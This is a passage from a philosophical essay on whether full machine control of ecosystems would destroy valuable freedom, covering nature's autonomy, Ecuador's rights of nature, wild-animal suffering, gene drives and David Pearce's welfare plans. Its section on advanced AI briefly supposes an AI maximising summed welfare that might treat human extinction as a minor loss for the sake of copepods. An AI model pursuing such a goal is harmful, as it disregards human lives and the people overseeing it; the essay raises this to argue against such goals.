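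If freedom is a constraint, premise 3 means that whoever imposes full control wrongs the villagers. Offering them a longer list of crops doesn't excuse that wrong, just as giving a prisoner a large library doesn't excuse a kidnapper. Treating freedom as a constraint therefore avoids the difficulty about counting. A constraint doesn't have to be absolute, and Nozick left open whether people may break one to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

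But a constraint protects people only against being wronged. If every adult in the valley freely agreed to full control, it would be hard to say which of them the manager had wronged, though their children would not have agreed to it. Full control might also arise without anyone imposing it. One village might buy flood forecasts and the next automatic sluices, until a single system ran everything, without any purchase having violated anyone's rights. A critic who treats freedom only as a constraint would have no objection to that valley. To object, she would also have to count freedom as a good the villagers had lost and weigh that loss against their gains.

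## Whether nature can be autonomous, and whether that matters

If the people of a valley drifted into full machine control by buying one useful device after another, this might wrong none of them, but their river would no longer cut its own bed. Under Premise 2, that is also a loss. A river has no plans to frustrate, so a critic of full control has to explain what the river lost when the sluices were installed and why that matters.

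In *Respecting Nature's Autonomy in Relationship with Humanity* (2005), Ned Hettinger counts nature as autonomous when humans are not the predominant influence on it. People can therefore affect a place a good deal before it stops being autonomous. His examples are a geyser, a watered tree, a propped-up rock arch and a managed deer population.

Preponderance is hard to measure in all four. At Wai-O-Tapu in New Zealand, staff put soap into the Lady Knox Geyser every morning so that it erupts for visitors at 10:15. They control the timing, but the heat and water come from underground without their help. A hiker who empties her bottle over a pine in a dry week hardly affects it, while a lemon tree in a desert courtyard survives only if somebody waters it. A steel prop may leave a sandstone arch unaltered, but from the day the arch would have fallen, it stands because people put the prop there.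 Wardens who cull deer to a fixed number each autumn control the herd's size, but the deer still choose their mates and paths, so a herd can be autonomous in one respect and not in another.

If humans had full control, nature would lose its autonomy in every respect for which they set a target. It is harder to say whether nature loses autonomy when a manager is ready to intervene but doesn't. Suppose a manager leaves a marsh alone for a century because every forecast shows it doing what the manager wants, but would step in if that changed. The marsh is still autonomous if only actual influence counts, but if readiness to interfere also counts, as Pettit thinks it does between people, the marsh lost its autonomy when the manager began to watch over it.

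Hettinger also holds that human influence is less like domination when nature influences people in return. A family that dams a stream for a carp pond may find that the carp keep dying, give up and learn to like eels, in which case the stream has changed what they want. If this is the kind of influence that makes a relationship less like domination, a machine manager with fixed targets would never undergo it, however many sensors it had. The manager would respond to the valley all day long, but like Ashby's perfect regulator, it would respond to disturbances in order to cancel them. A frost would change what the manager did without changing its targets.

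### Leaving nature alone

Some philosophers want people to do more than limit their influence. Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), argues for a duty of non-interference, which forbids people to restrict the freedom of wild organisms and requires a hands-off policy towards whole ecosystems. He bases it on the worth of individual living things. He thinks each has a good of its own, since even a pine, which feels nothing, can do well or badly. Even so, people may defend themselves against dangerous organisms, and they owe amends for harm they have done, which can mean repairing a habitat.

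In *The Liberation of Humanity and Nature*, Eric Katz (2002) is suspicious even of repairing nature, and cites the redesign and restoration of damaged forests as an example of domination. As King points out, this criticism depends on a view of nature that excludes human influence, and Katz openly endorses a dualism between nature and culture.

Katz uses Fire Island, a sandbar off the coast of New York State, to illustrate what freedom from domination would look like. The sea keeps moving the sand, which threatens houses, beaches and a rare forest. He imagines an identical island without people, where the moving sand is not a problem for anyone. That island is autonomous because it develops without human designs. On the real island, he recommends the least intrusive policy that would protect the beaches and the endangered species, which is adding sand rather than building jetties or sea walls.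 But adding sand is still substantial interference, and Katz counts restoration as domination. This suggests that in practice he, like Hettinger, has to ask how much interference is too much.

Taylor and Katz would condemn full control, but their principles also count against many smaller measures that most conservationists support. A critic of full control doesn't need principles this strict. She can approve of adding sand to one beach and still object to a manager that determines the shape of every coast.

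### Stability and wildness

People often defend ecosystems as stable or complete. If those are the qualities that matter, a critic of machine management should probably welcome a competent manager, which could keep an ecosystem far more stable than it would be on its own.

Hettinger and Throop (1999) argue in *Refocusing Ecocentrism* that defenders of ecosystems should rely on wildness rather than stability. Their main example is the wolves of Yellowstone. The government had wiped them out by 1940 through poisoning, trapping and shooting, and biologists brought wolves back in the 1990s. Supporters of the wolves' return said that the park was incomplete without them and that it had lost its balance, because the elk had multiplied and eaten so much aspen and willow that the beavers declined.

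Hettinger and Throop think both reasons rest on doubtful ecology. Many populations rise and fall without a regular pattern. Fossils suggest that species respond separately to a changing climate, so few of today's communities on land existed in their present form 10,000 years ago. Diverse ecosystems aren't reliably more stable either. Some salt marshes on the US east coast are quite stable although a single grass covers vast areas of them. If fires and droughts repeatedly disturb an ecosystem, it is odd to blame people merely for disturbing it.

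The philosopher J. Baird Callicott tried to rescue the older view by saying that people should disturb nature only at the scales of space and time at which disturbances normally happen. Hettinger and Throop reply that this rule would let people wipe out species deliberately, as long as they kept to the normal rate of extinction, and would rule out large restoration projects.

A place is wild, roughly, to the extent that people have not altered or controlled it. On this view, killing Yellowstone's wolves was bad because officials had decided what the park would contain, and bringing them back undid part of that decision. Hettinger and Throop don't try to persuade readers who think that only people or individual animals matter. But for anyone who values ecosystems, the verdict on full control depends on whether they prize stability or wildness. A machine that held wolves, elk and aspen at steady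 numbers would satisfy a defender of stability, but a defender of wildness would object to it more strongly as its control became more effective.

Wildness can't be the only thing that matters, because a smallpox virus is wild too. The philosopher Robert Elliot treats naturalness as one of several properties that add value to a thing. On that view, wildness could make a rich forest better without making a virus good.

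### Respect for what people do not control

Hailwood (2000), in *The Value of Nature's Otherness*, suggests that nature is worth valuing because it is not us and operates independently of human purposes. Something can be other in this sense and still be familiar, as the weather is. Otherness is also not limited to wilderness, since herring gulls and insects come to street corners without anyone bringing them there.

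Hailwood thinks fear is the wrong ground for this respect. A sailor respects a treacherous sea because it could drown her, and if a manager calmed the sea she would lose that reason. Hailwood means a concern for the sea itself, which could outlast the danger. He also rejects the philosopher Keekok Lee's argument that people should respect nature partly because they depend on it entirely, while it doesn't depend on them. He points out that nobody depends on one small rock on Mars, although the rock is as independent of humanity as anything could be. Lee's argument would also fail in a fully managed valley, because the woods and the river would depend on the manager.

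Hailwood calls the value of nature's otherness final but extrinsic because it depends on nature's relation to people, as the value of wilderness does in Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's example. He says he isn't trying to prove that nature has this value, only to show how best to understand it if it does.

In *On green* (2024), Joe Carlsmith considers the same attitude as someone half inclined to give it up. "Green" is his name for an outlook that respects nature and is wary of remaking it, taken from the colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering. He finds the idea of someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber repugnant. The usual explanations, that the forest might yield a vaccine, that other people enjoy the tree or that animals live in it, don't account for his reaction. He doesn't think the tree is conscious, and talk of its rights seems strained to him. He still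 feels that a kind of respect is missing, but admits that the feeling may not survive reflection, since it seems to depend on the tree being so big and so old.

Carlsmith is more confident about the pleasure people take in things they haven't mastered. Surfers, dancers and friends respond to something that can surprise them. He retells an old story in which God could have had a perfectly obedient world but created free beings because otherwise he would have been alone. People might lose some of this pleasure in a future where they controlled nearly everything. "Where will we seek wildness if the world has been tamed?" he asks. But he expects a good future to be far better overall than the present, even if something is lost, and he warns that the wrong sort of green could lead people badly astray.

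Carlsmith also discusses G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with better ones. He connects it with the grief over Sudan, the last male northern white rhinoceros, who died in 2018. This conservatism is a poor objection to full control, because a manager might be extremely good at preserving rhinoceroses. Only someone who cares whether the rhinoceroses direct their own lives would have grounds to object to such a manager.

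### A machine that no human directs

Hettinger, Katz and Hailwood all describe nature's freedom as freedom from human beings. If engineers set the targets for a machine-managed valley, the machine is their tool and the valley isn't autonomous. It is less clear that the valley lacks this freedom if the engineers died long ago and the machine has since revised its aims until nobody would recognise them, or if the machine came from another planet.

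| What nature's freedom requires | Engineers set the machine's targets | Humans built it, but nobody directs it | It has no human origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lack the preponderant influence | Lost | Lost only if the builders' influence lasts | Kept |
| No human designs shape it | Lost | Lost only if the machine's designs count as human | Kept |
| Human action did not bring it about, even by accident | Lost | Lost | Kept |
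| It is other than us | Lost | Lost only if the machine counts as one of us | Kept |
| No controller settles its state by design | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The third row follows Elliot's definition of the artificial, which covers whatever human action brings about, "intentionally or otherwise". Humans built the machine, so everything it did to the valley would count as artificial. By Hettinger's measure, the valley might recover its autonomy once the machine's aims were no longer human, even if the sluices kept moving exactly as before. Hailwood's otherness also includes any intelligent, tool-making creatures that aren't human. If such creatures came from another star and ran the valley, their management would be part of the nature he asks people to respect.

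One reason to prefer the broad definition in the last row is that few people who mourned the river would be comforted to learn that its manager was foreign. That definition shouldn't count beavers as managers, even though they dam streams and drown trees, because a beaver has no target for the valley and doesn't correct what other animals do. The definition is also awkward for believers who think God arranges the fall of every sparrow, since it implies that nature has never been autonomous. A believer who wanted to keep the idea of autonomous nature could say, as in Carlsmith's story, that God chose not to settle everything.

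The human-centred definitions make better sense as guides to what people should do. Someone who thinks humans should restrain themselves can say that people did wrong when they built the machine and released it, just as a man who lets a dog loose among sheep shares the blame for the harm it does. Taylor's duties apply to any moral agent, human or not, so a machine that could reason morally would have its own duty to leave the woods alone. But premise 1 concerns managers of every kind, so for the liberty argument to cover them all, premise 2 has to count any designing controller as ending nature's independence.

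### Evolution and the rights of nature

The manager may take away a process more than a place. *Ecocentrism in Insufficient* (2023) argues that intrinsic value lies mainly in evolution, rather than in the ecosystems and variety of species it has produced, and that evolution should be respected as autonomous. On this view, a manager could keep every species in the valley alive, in its present numbers, and still destroy what mattered most. To keep the wolf population at a target, it must choose which wolves to remove, and so which genes survive. Even if it chose at random, it would have prevented the famines and hard winters that would have favoured some wolves over others.

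People already influence evolution without meaning to. For example, where fleets take the largest cod, fish that mature young and small tend to leave more offspring. Under full control, such changes would be deliberate.

Article 71 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution explicitly protects evolution. It gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Any person or community may ask the authorities to enforce this right, even if the damage does not affect them. Article 72 adds a right to restoration.

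Ecuadorian courts have applied these articles unevenly. In 2011 the provincial court in Loja ruled in favour of the Vilcabamba River, into which a provincial government had dumped rock and soil while widening a road. In 2013 judges refused to stop the Mirador copper mine. The Constitutional Court went much further in 2021, when it barred mining from Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest. It held that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people, and that a serious risk of extinctions or lasting ecosystem damage justified a ban even without scientific certainty. In January 2022 it extended the rights of nature to individual wild animals.

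In all these cases, people were accused of damaging nature. Nobody has asked an Ecuadorian court whether a project would violate Article 71 by keeping an ecosystem healthy through constant control. The article's mention of evolutionary processes suggests that such a project would. But the article also mentions maintenance, and the manager's lawyers could argue that no one maintains life cycles more reliably than the manager.

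Giving a natural object legal rights can also give someone power over it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and created an office of two people to act for it, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes of the river. Those guardians could refuse a sluice on the river's behalf or consent to one. In a 1977 essay that Katz discusses, the political theorist John Rodman complained that granting rights to natural objects as convenient legal fictions was not enough to liberate nature.

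### Whether there is any independent nature to protect

Autonomy means self-rule, and a river has no self. According to the class notes *Dale Jamieson, "Respect for Nature," pp. 188-193*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson defines domination as an agent's power to overwhelm a subject's autonomy. On that definition, nobody can dominate a geyser. And if the machine managing the valley has no will, as some philosophers argued about algorithms, there would be neither a master nor a subject, however complete the control.

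Katz answers that nature can develop "in its own way" without having a plan, as long as it is free of human plans. He applies this even to rocks. Climbers in American parks hammer metal bolts into cliffs and often leave them there, and Katz says a cliff without bolts has a kind of freedom that a bolted cliff lacks.

We can therefore speak of a river's independence, but it amounts to much less than a person's freedom. A master's control is bad for the slave, whereas nobody has shown that bolts are bad for a cliff. A critic can fairly say that the manager dominates the river if she means that it controls the river, but she would need a further argument to show that it oppresses the river.

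Another objection is that people have already touched everything. In *The End of Nature* (1989), the American writer Bill McKibben argued that by changing the climate people had made every spot on Earth artificial. Hettinger, in *Valuing Naturalness in the Anthropocene*, cites a 2007 estimate that less than 20 percent of the land has escaped direct human influence. But *On the Concept of Independent Nature* criticises McKibben for writing as though any human modification makes a place wholly artificial. Hettinger's test of preponderance allows for degrees, and so does the ordinary distinction between influence and control. People have warmed the whole atmosphere, but nobody decides where the next storm will go. If anything, as untouched land shrinks, defenders of wildness have more reason to worry about what remains.

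In *Against Nature* (1996), as Katz describes it, the philosopher Steven Vogel asks how nature can be independent of humans when people know it only through their own ideas and activity, and keep altering it. There may then be no "nature in itself" for anyone to liberate. Katz replies that nobody knows human beings in themselves either. People always meet one another in social roles, such as parent, worker or citizen, yet they can still recognise slave labour. Katz says that, as a parent, he can't always tell where education ends and indoctrination begins, but he can still recognise parents who oppress their children. He thinks people can similarly tell that damming a free-flowing river interferes with it.

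The comparison with people is weaker than Katz suggests because a river, unlike a slave objecting to her master's treatment, can't tell anyone whether a fishpond is a serious interference or a trivial one. But his reply is adequate against full control, which is as clear a case of interference as there could be.

Vogel also argued in a 2003 essay that artefacts have a wild side too. A house settles, leaks and grows mould in ways its architect never intended. If he is right, a replanted forest soon escapes the control of the people who planted it, and Katz is too quick to call restoration domination. But this doesn't help the defender of full control, because the manager would notice and correct each unintended change, removing the wildness Vogel finds in artefacts along with all other wildness.

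Others say humans are part of nature, so a managed valley is as natural as a beaver pond. According to the notes *Hettinger & Throop on Wildness and Ecocentrism*, the two philosophers accept that people are wild in some ways, such as when they age or act on instinct. But they think it would be a grave mistake to treat human influence like that of any other species, because explaining what people do takes politics, economics, religion and morality, which hardly anything else in nature involves. Carlsmith observes that if everything real counts as Nature, then Nature can't guide anyone, since felling the redwood would be as natural as sparing it. That is a good reason not to look to nature for instructions, but it doesn't erase the river's independence, because one part of nature can still control all the others.

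### Duties to ecosystems and reasons for restraint

The ecologist Jonathan Newman's 2025 preprint, *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, replies to a declaration by 33 ecologists that appeals to the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. A later version, with the milder title *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, distinguishes between valuing an ecosystem for its own sake, which many people do, and owing it something. People can wrong an ecosystem only if it has the kind of value that creates duties regardless of what anyone cares about. The usual grounds for such duties are consciousness, interests or welfare, and ecosystems have none of these. A lake may work well or badly, as a pump does, but the lake itself is not better or worse off as a result.

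Newman argues that valuing ecosystems on some other ground, such as their integrity, would leave people without guidance when values conflict. He imagines a rainforest reserve whose managers forbid the Indigenous people who live there to hunt or clear land. If the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't settle whether the ban is right.

This second argument is less damaging than the first. Premise 3 is only that losing nature's independence is bad, which could be true even if nobody knew how to rank that loss against hunger. Someone who must choose between keeping a promise and helping an injured stranger likewise has two real reasons and no formula for comparing them, and Newman grants that people can sometimes resolve such conflicts sensibly. But Newman's demand for a ranking is a fair objection to premise 4, that the loss is bad enough to justify refusing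 or limiting full control.

His first argument means that critics shouldn't say the manager wrongs the river, unless somebody finds a better ground for duties to ecosystems. They can still say that a free river is valuable for its own sake. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, defends a weak kind of intrinsic value, which leaves open whether a thing has moral standing. Newman accepts something similar, but thinks the resulting reasons depend on what people care about. An earlier draft, *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, gives the example of a coffee cup that somebody treasures because her late mother drank from it every day. Anyone who deliberately breaks it wrongs her, not the cup. If the same is true of rivers, the manager could avoid wronging anyone by raising villagers who didn't care about rivers.

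The replies about selves, untouched land and humans as part of nature concern only what independence is, and someone could accept them all and still not care about it. Some arguments for leaving nature alone don't require rivers to have final value. Carlsmith's pleasure in meeting what he hasn't mastered is a human good, which people would lose in a fully managed world even if the river's freedom had no value in itself. His respect for the redwood may be a reason for people to hold back, whatever the tree's own value. Jamieson, according to the notes on his work, treats respect for nature as a virtue and as a way of respecting ourselves, so it can also give people a reason for restraint. But Hettinger and Throop's case for wildness, Hailwood's for otherness and the case for evolution all depend on final value, and Taylor's depends on the worth of each living thing.

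A variation on a thought experiment separates the two kinds of argument. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley asked whether the last man on Earth would do anything wrong if he destroyed every living thing he could. Suppose instead that the last engineer, shortly before she dies, switches on a machine that will manage the whole planet for ever. Someone who cares only about human restraint can criticise her. But if she dies without touching the switch, and years later a fault starts the machine, nobody has failed to show restraint, and there is no one left to miss the wild. Only someone who values wild things for their own sake can say that the planet is then worse off.

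## Freedom and suffering among wild animals

A wolf, unlike a river, can be frightened, hungry or content, so a manager that takes control of the valley's wolves can make them better or worse off. Philosophers who begin with the interests of individual animals therefore don't have to decide whether wild places have final value, but they still disagree about management. Some think wild animals most need people to leave them free to live in their own way. Others think most wild animals die so young and so painfully that people should take charge of nature once they know how.

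### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka made the best-known case for leaving wild animals free. They hold that people may not kill or harm any animal for human benefit, and that people's other duties to an animal depend on its relation to them. In their view, dogs and cows live in human society and should share in its public health care. Wild animals live in their own communities, which people should treat as one country treats another.

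*A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (Donaldson and Kymlicka, 2013) argues that wild animals can have sovereignty even though lions and gazelles don't get along or govern anything together. On this view, sovereignty protects those who depend on a territory from invaders and colonists, and both species would lose if somebody ploughed up the savannah. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore assign sovereignty to whole habitats, such as a reef or a watershed, for the sake of the animals in them. People would then have to stop building roads, mines and towns on wild land.

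A sovereign community also has to be competent. In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, Horta (2013) criticises Donaldson and Kymlicka's book and quotes its definition of competence as "the ability to respond to the challenges that a community faces", together with giving members a social setting in which they can flourish. Competence doesn't require everyone to be safe. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that some countries have almost 100 times as many violent crimes per head as others, yet nobody thinks Japan may take over Honduras to protect Hondurans. They add that wild animals are better than people at living within their ecological means.

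They allow a good deal of help. A hiker may make a noise to save a deer from a predator, and vets may vaccinate animals against a new disease that would devastate an ecosystem. People should also run refuges for animals that their roads have injured. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka explains why he would not go further. If people guaranteed one species its food, its numbers would rise and other species would suffer. People would then have to protect those species too, and would end up keeping each one in its own fenced space with its own food supply. He thinks this would violate the animals' right to live autonomously even if it worked.

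By this standard, the valley's manager could vaccinate the deer and then withdraw, but it could not hold the wolves at a fixed number forever, even if they were healthy. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that people may restrain a drunk who is walking towards a cliff, because he regains his liberty when he is sober, but wolves under permanent management would never regain theirs.

### The arithmetic of early death

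The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta objects that a community may persist even when nearly all its members do not live to reproduce. If a population stays the same size, each pair leaves an average of two young that live to reproduce. So if a pair has *N* young in its lifetime, each has a 2/*N* chance of reproducing.

| Young per pair in a lifetime | Young that reproduce, on average | Young that don't | Chance of reproducing |
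|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |

In species with thousands of young, almost all of those that don't reproduce die early, though a few grow up and fail to find a mate. The result hardly depends on the population being exactly stable. Even if the population doubled every generation, 9,996 of the 10,000 would still leave no young.

Skill can't change this for long. If every frog in a marsh became better at avoiding herons, there would be more frogs until food or space ran short, and the average would fall back to two. Biologists use the term r-strategists for species that have many young and give them little care, and K-strategists for species that have few and look after them. Many species fall in between. Horta says the great majority of animals, including most fish, amphibians and invertebrates, are r-strategists. He concludes that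 wild animals are in a "permanent state of humanitarian catastrophe". He says parents may let their children take risks, but may not let them swim among crocodiles.

His objection is strong because Donaldson and Kymlicka also care about individuals, so they can't call frogs competent merely because the species survives. Kymlicka concedes in the GBS Schweiz interview that the principled argument for sovereignty "is weak" for species with huge numbers of offspring. Sovereignty suits elephants and wolves much better. For tadpoles, Kymlicka appeals instead to the effects of intervention on other animals. Fish and birds eat tadpoles, so rescuing the tadpoles would mean feeding the fish and birds, which would start the chain of interventions again. But then the tadpoles die so that others can live freely, and Horta denies that the sovereignty of a few long-lived social species justifies abandoning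 all other animals.

### From early death to net suffering

Horta also holds that the lives of sentient animals typically contain much more suffering than well-being. The arithmetic alone doesn't show this, because it counts deaths and doesn't measure what the animals feel. Many fish die as eggs or as larvae a few millimetres long, and nobody knows when a larva begins to feel anything, if it ever does. The balance also depends on how long dying takes, how bad it is, and whether the animal enjoyed anything first.

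Suppose a pair of fish has 10,000 young. Two live for five years and find every hour mildly pleasant, for a total of about 87,600 pleasant hours. The other 9,998 feel nothing until a last hour of pain. If all of them can suffer, the pain outweighs the pleasure only if an hour of dying is at least about nine times as bad as an ordinary hour is good. If 9,000 of them die before they can feel anything, it has to be about 88 times as bad. If dying takes a minute instead of an hour, both figures are 60 times higher.

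Being eaten alive may well be 88 times as bad as an hour of swimming is pleasant, so the pessimists could be right that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. But their argument depends on premises like this one, which biologists have hardly begun to test. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of evolution to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff reported an error in the model, and once they corrected it, the model no longer showed which was greater.

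Someone could also refuse to add up hours of pleasure and suffering across animals. If the two survivors' pleasure does nothing for the 9,998 young that died, those deaths may be a reason to help whatever the total is. The case for intervention then depends less on net suffering, though it still requires that the young can suffer.

### Managing animals or redesigning them

Horta favours research before any attempt to take over nature, along with the vaccinations and rescues that Donaldson and Kymlicka already support. The two sides would therefore agree about most of what people could do today, but they disagree about the goal. Horta thinks a managed nature could resemble an animal sanctuary more than a zoo. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that a sanctuary can keep people off a coral reef, but stopping the fish from eating one another would require keeping them in separate compartments.

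Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, looks for a way to help wild animals without confining them. An edited gene normally passes to about half of an animal's young. In a gene drive, the gene cuts the partner chromosome and the cell repairs the cut by copying the gene across, so nearly all the young inherit it. If a share *q* of the copies of a gene in a population carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

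1 − (1 − *q*)²,

provided that the animals mate at random, the copying never fails and the new trait doesn't affect survival. A drive that starts at 1 percent then passes 99 percent in nine generations. Researchers have spread traits through mosquitoes this way in the laboratory.

Johannsen would ideally use gene drives to make r-strategists have fewer young and care for them better, and to turn carnivores into herbivores. The laboratory animals used to develop these changes would suffer captivity and perhaps worse. In a 1985 experiment with an older technique, all 19 pigs that grew up with a human growth hormone gene were sterile, and several had arthritis or ulcers. But Johannsen argues that these harms fall on a few animals at the start, whereas conventional management would restrict wild animals permanently. Once released, the animals could go where they liked.

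A gene drive would avoid the need to fence foxes in, but somebody would still have decided what their descendants eat and how many cubs they have, so foxes would lose much of their freedom to evolve in unplanned directions. The descendants couldn't resent this, as Habermas feared a designed child might. Johannsen admits that people might need further drives to deal with side effects, such as a boom in rabbits after the foxes stopped eating them. If each correction required another, the harm would continue after the first intervention. An abstract on the Australian National University's philosophy website dismisses the whole movement to engineer predators and breeding habits as "untethered to the realities of biology". Johannsen thinks that gene drives deserve research, and that altering the animals' behaviour may prove impossible.

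The British philosopher David Pearce goes much further towards full control. In *Reprogramming The Biosphere* (2020), he writes that AI, robots, gene drives and fertility control will make the level of suffering in the biosphere "an adjustable parameter". *Reprogramming Predators*, an essay on his BLTC website, proposes computer-controlled contraception for zebra and buffalo once lions have died out or changed their diet. He told io9 that if people insisted on keeping tigers and crocodiles, the animals would need neurochips and GPS tracking to prevent accidents.

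Pearce's most detailed plan is BLTC's *A Welfare State For Elephants?*, which he wrote in 2012 and updated in 2015. Each of the about 500,000 elephants then in Africa would get a tracking chip, vaccinations and, where necessary, contraceptives. Remote sensors could monitor stress hormones. People would bring food in severe droughts. Old elephants, which starve when their sixth and usually last set of molars wears out, would get false teeth. He estimates the cost at $2.5 billion a year, or $5,000 per elephant, and thinks most elephants would need far less.

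Pearce says the elephants would still be "free-living", though no longer wild, just as people who take medicine are no less human. For most of the year, an elephant might not notice the system. But Pearce also says elephant populations can grow by 4 or 5 percent a year in good conditions. At 4.5 percent, half a million elephants would become a million in about 16 years. The more calves and old elephants the system saved, the more births it would have to prevent, and Pearce accepts that people would have to choose how many elephants there are. This is the chain of interventions Kymlicka describes, within a single species. Pearce replies that the alternatives are culling whole families or letting calves starve, and an elephant might well prefer the contraceptive if she understood the choice.

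### Whether animals have an interest in freedom

If an elephant in Pearce's system lives longer and suffers less, the system may not wrong her. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argued in 2009, and again in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. People do, because they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. A deer can't reflect on her goals in this way. On his view, confinement harms her only if it hurts or frustrates her or deprives her of something she would have enjoyed, so a fence she never wants to cross doesn't harm her.

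Animals seem to like choosing. In experiments that the psychologist Charles Catania ran in the 1970s, pigeons tended to prefer having two keys to peck over having one, although both options gave the same food. Animals may also benefit from having a choice. When two giant pandas at San Diego Zoo could move freely between their exhibit and a private room, they seemed less agitated and had less stress hormone in their urine. Cochrane can accept both findings, because a manager that cared about welfare would let the pandas move between the two spaces. A right to choose would go further, forbidding the manager to take the choice away even if the animal ended up just as well off.

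The philosopher Andreas Schmidt replied in 2015 that freedom can be an important goal even if animals value it only for its results. Nobody knows which options a given animal will need, so people should protect its freedom in general. Ian Carter found the same non-specific value in human freedom, and in both cases the value depends on this uncertainty. A manager that could predict which options each deer would use could keep those and close the rest.

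Donaldson and Kymlicka claim that some animals also have an interest in being "authors of their own lives" and taking their own risks. They agree with Horta that this is more plausible for social species that raise few young. They also cite the historian Jason Hribal, who collected cases of animals that were still trying to escape or attacking their keepers after years in captivity. Such resistance is good evidence that those animals were badly off, but weaker evidence of an interest in freedom itself, because an elephant may be running from chains, boredom or loneliness.

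In an interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka grants that after many generations of domestication, the descendants of today's wild animals might be happy in a well-managed zoo. He objects that people must not sacrifice the animals now alive to produce them. This objection concerns the transition and wouldn't apply if it had been completed long ago. Anyone who thinks the contented descendants have still lost something therefore needs to show that freedom matters to them apart from their welfare. The corresponding claim about people rests largely on their wish to run their own lives, and it is doubtful how many animals have such a wish.

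### Nussbaum on animals in a human-dominated world

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that people can still leave wild animals alone. In a 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books, she asks whether "the wild" exists and whose interests the idea serves. People already decide which forests remain and where rivers flow, and they are changing the climate. Nussbaum concludes that people are responsible for animals everywhere, and that declining to help is also a use of their power. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she argues that each animal should have the chance to live a life characteristic of its species.

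Predation is a difficult case for Nussbaum because hunting is characteristic of tigers. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she distinguished the tiger's need to use its abilities from the gazelle's death, giving the example of a Bronx Zoo tiger that seemed satisfied with a heavy ball on a rope. She thinks humans should protect animals from predators where they can do so without causing greater harm, but she recognises that people know little about the effects of large interventions, and she calls her conclusions in the essay tentative.

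Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that hardly any pristine wilderness is left, but reply that degrees of wildness still matter. People who have warmed a marsh owe its animals help with the effects, but they aren't obliged to run the marsh. Nussbaum's argument would be stronger in a fully managed valley, because the manager would be responsible for every vole an owl caught and every storm it let through. Anyone who wants people to be able to leave animals alone with a clear conscience therefore has a reason to oppose building such a manager.

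### Advanced AI and wild animals

In 2015 Pearce thought redesigning predators was probably a century or more away. Rapid progress in AI has led some writers to take much shorter timescales seriously. They ask what a very capable machine would do about wild animals if people told it to intervene.

In March 2026 Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks) will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. Cheap cultivated meat might end animal farming, but nobody would have a similar economic reason to help wild animals. He expects developers to align such an AI with values close to those of an average person today, who mostly ignores suffering in the wild. A review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents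 on AI found only two that mentioned animal welfare, though the AI company Anthropic has since mentioned it in the document that guides its model Claude. He also fears that indifferent machines could spread animal life, and its suffering, to other planets.

Eckerström Liedholm defines things as going well for animals when the ratio of their positive to negative experiences is meaningfully higher than today's and greater than one. Because this definition does not include freedom, a planet of contented animals in enclosures would meet it and a planet of free animals with hard lives might not. An AI working towards that ratio would have no reason to leave animals alone for the sake of their freedom.

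He doesn't recommend giving a machine such a goal. Tiny animals are so numerous that an AI that simply added up welfare might count the death of all humans as a minor loss if it helped copepods, which are crustaceans often about a millimetre long. He prefers general guidance that includes concern for animals and leaves values open to change.

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* starts from Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want on reflection. Moret would include what all sentient beings would want. He argues that leaving animals out is like consulting only men, or only the head of the company that built the machine. Including them would at least make their own wishes count, including any wish to be left alone. But the machine would have to work out what a frog would want if it could think about its life,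 and the answer might depend more on the machine's theory than on the frog's own wishes.

Eckerström Liedholm, citing work by Soryl and Sandberg (2025), thinks it is extremely valuable to find out whether wild animals' lives are good or bad before anyone makes an irreversible decision about how many of these animals there should be. He thinks their lives are somewhat more likely than not to be bad overall, but he is very uncertain.

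AI could help with this research, but fieldwork, such as catching voles and taking their blood, is much slower than improving models on a computer. The case for large-scale intervention would be much weaker if biologists found that most young fish and frogs die before they can feel, or that they die within seconds. It would be stronger if larvae suffered for hours, or if the few surviving adults were also in pain most of the time.

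The case for leaving animals free would be stronger if animals with full access to food, shelter and treatment kept returning to riskier land. Researchers could test this by giving a herd a well-supplied reserve and leaving the gate open. If the animals stayed, they might prefer the reserve, or they might have forgotten how to live outside it. To tell which, the researchers would have to include animals that had recently lived in both places.

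## When control might be justified, and what it would have to leave free

Someone may believe that full control would take something valuable from villagers, rivers and perhaps wolves, and still prefer it to the alternative. Premise 4 of the argument from liberty holds that the loss is serious enough to justify refusing or limiting full control. The best-known writers in favour of strong ecological government accept that freedom has value, but think an emergency may leave people no other way to survive.

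### The argument from necessity

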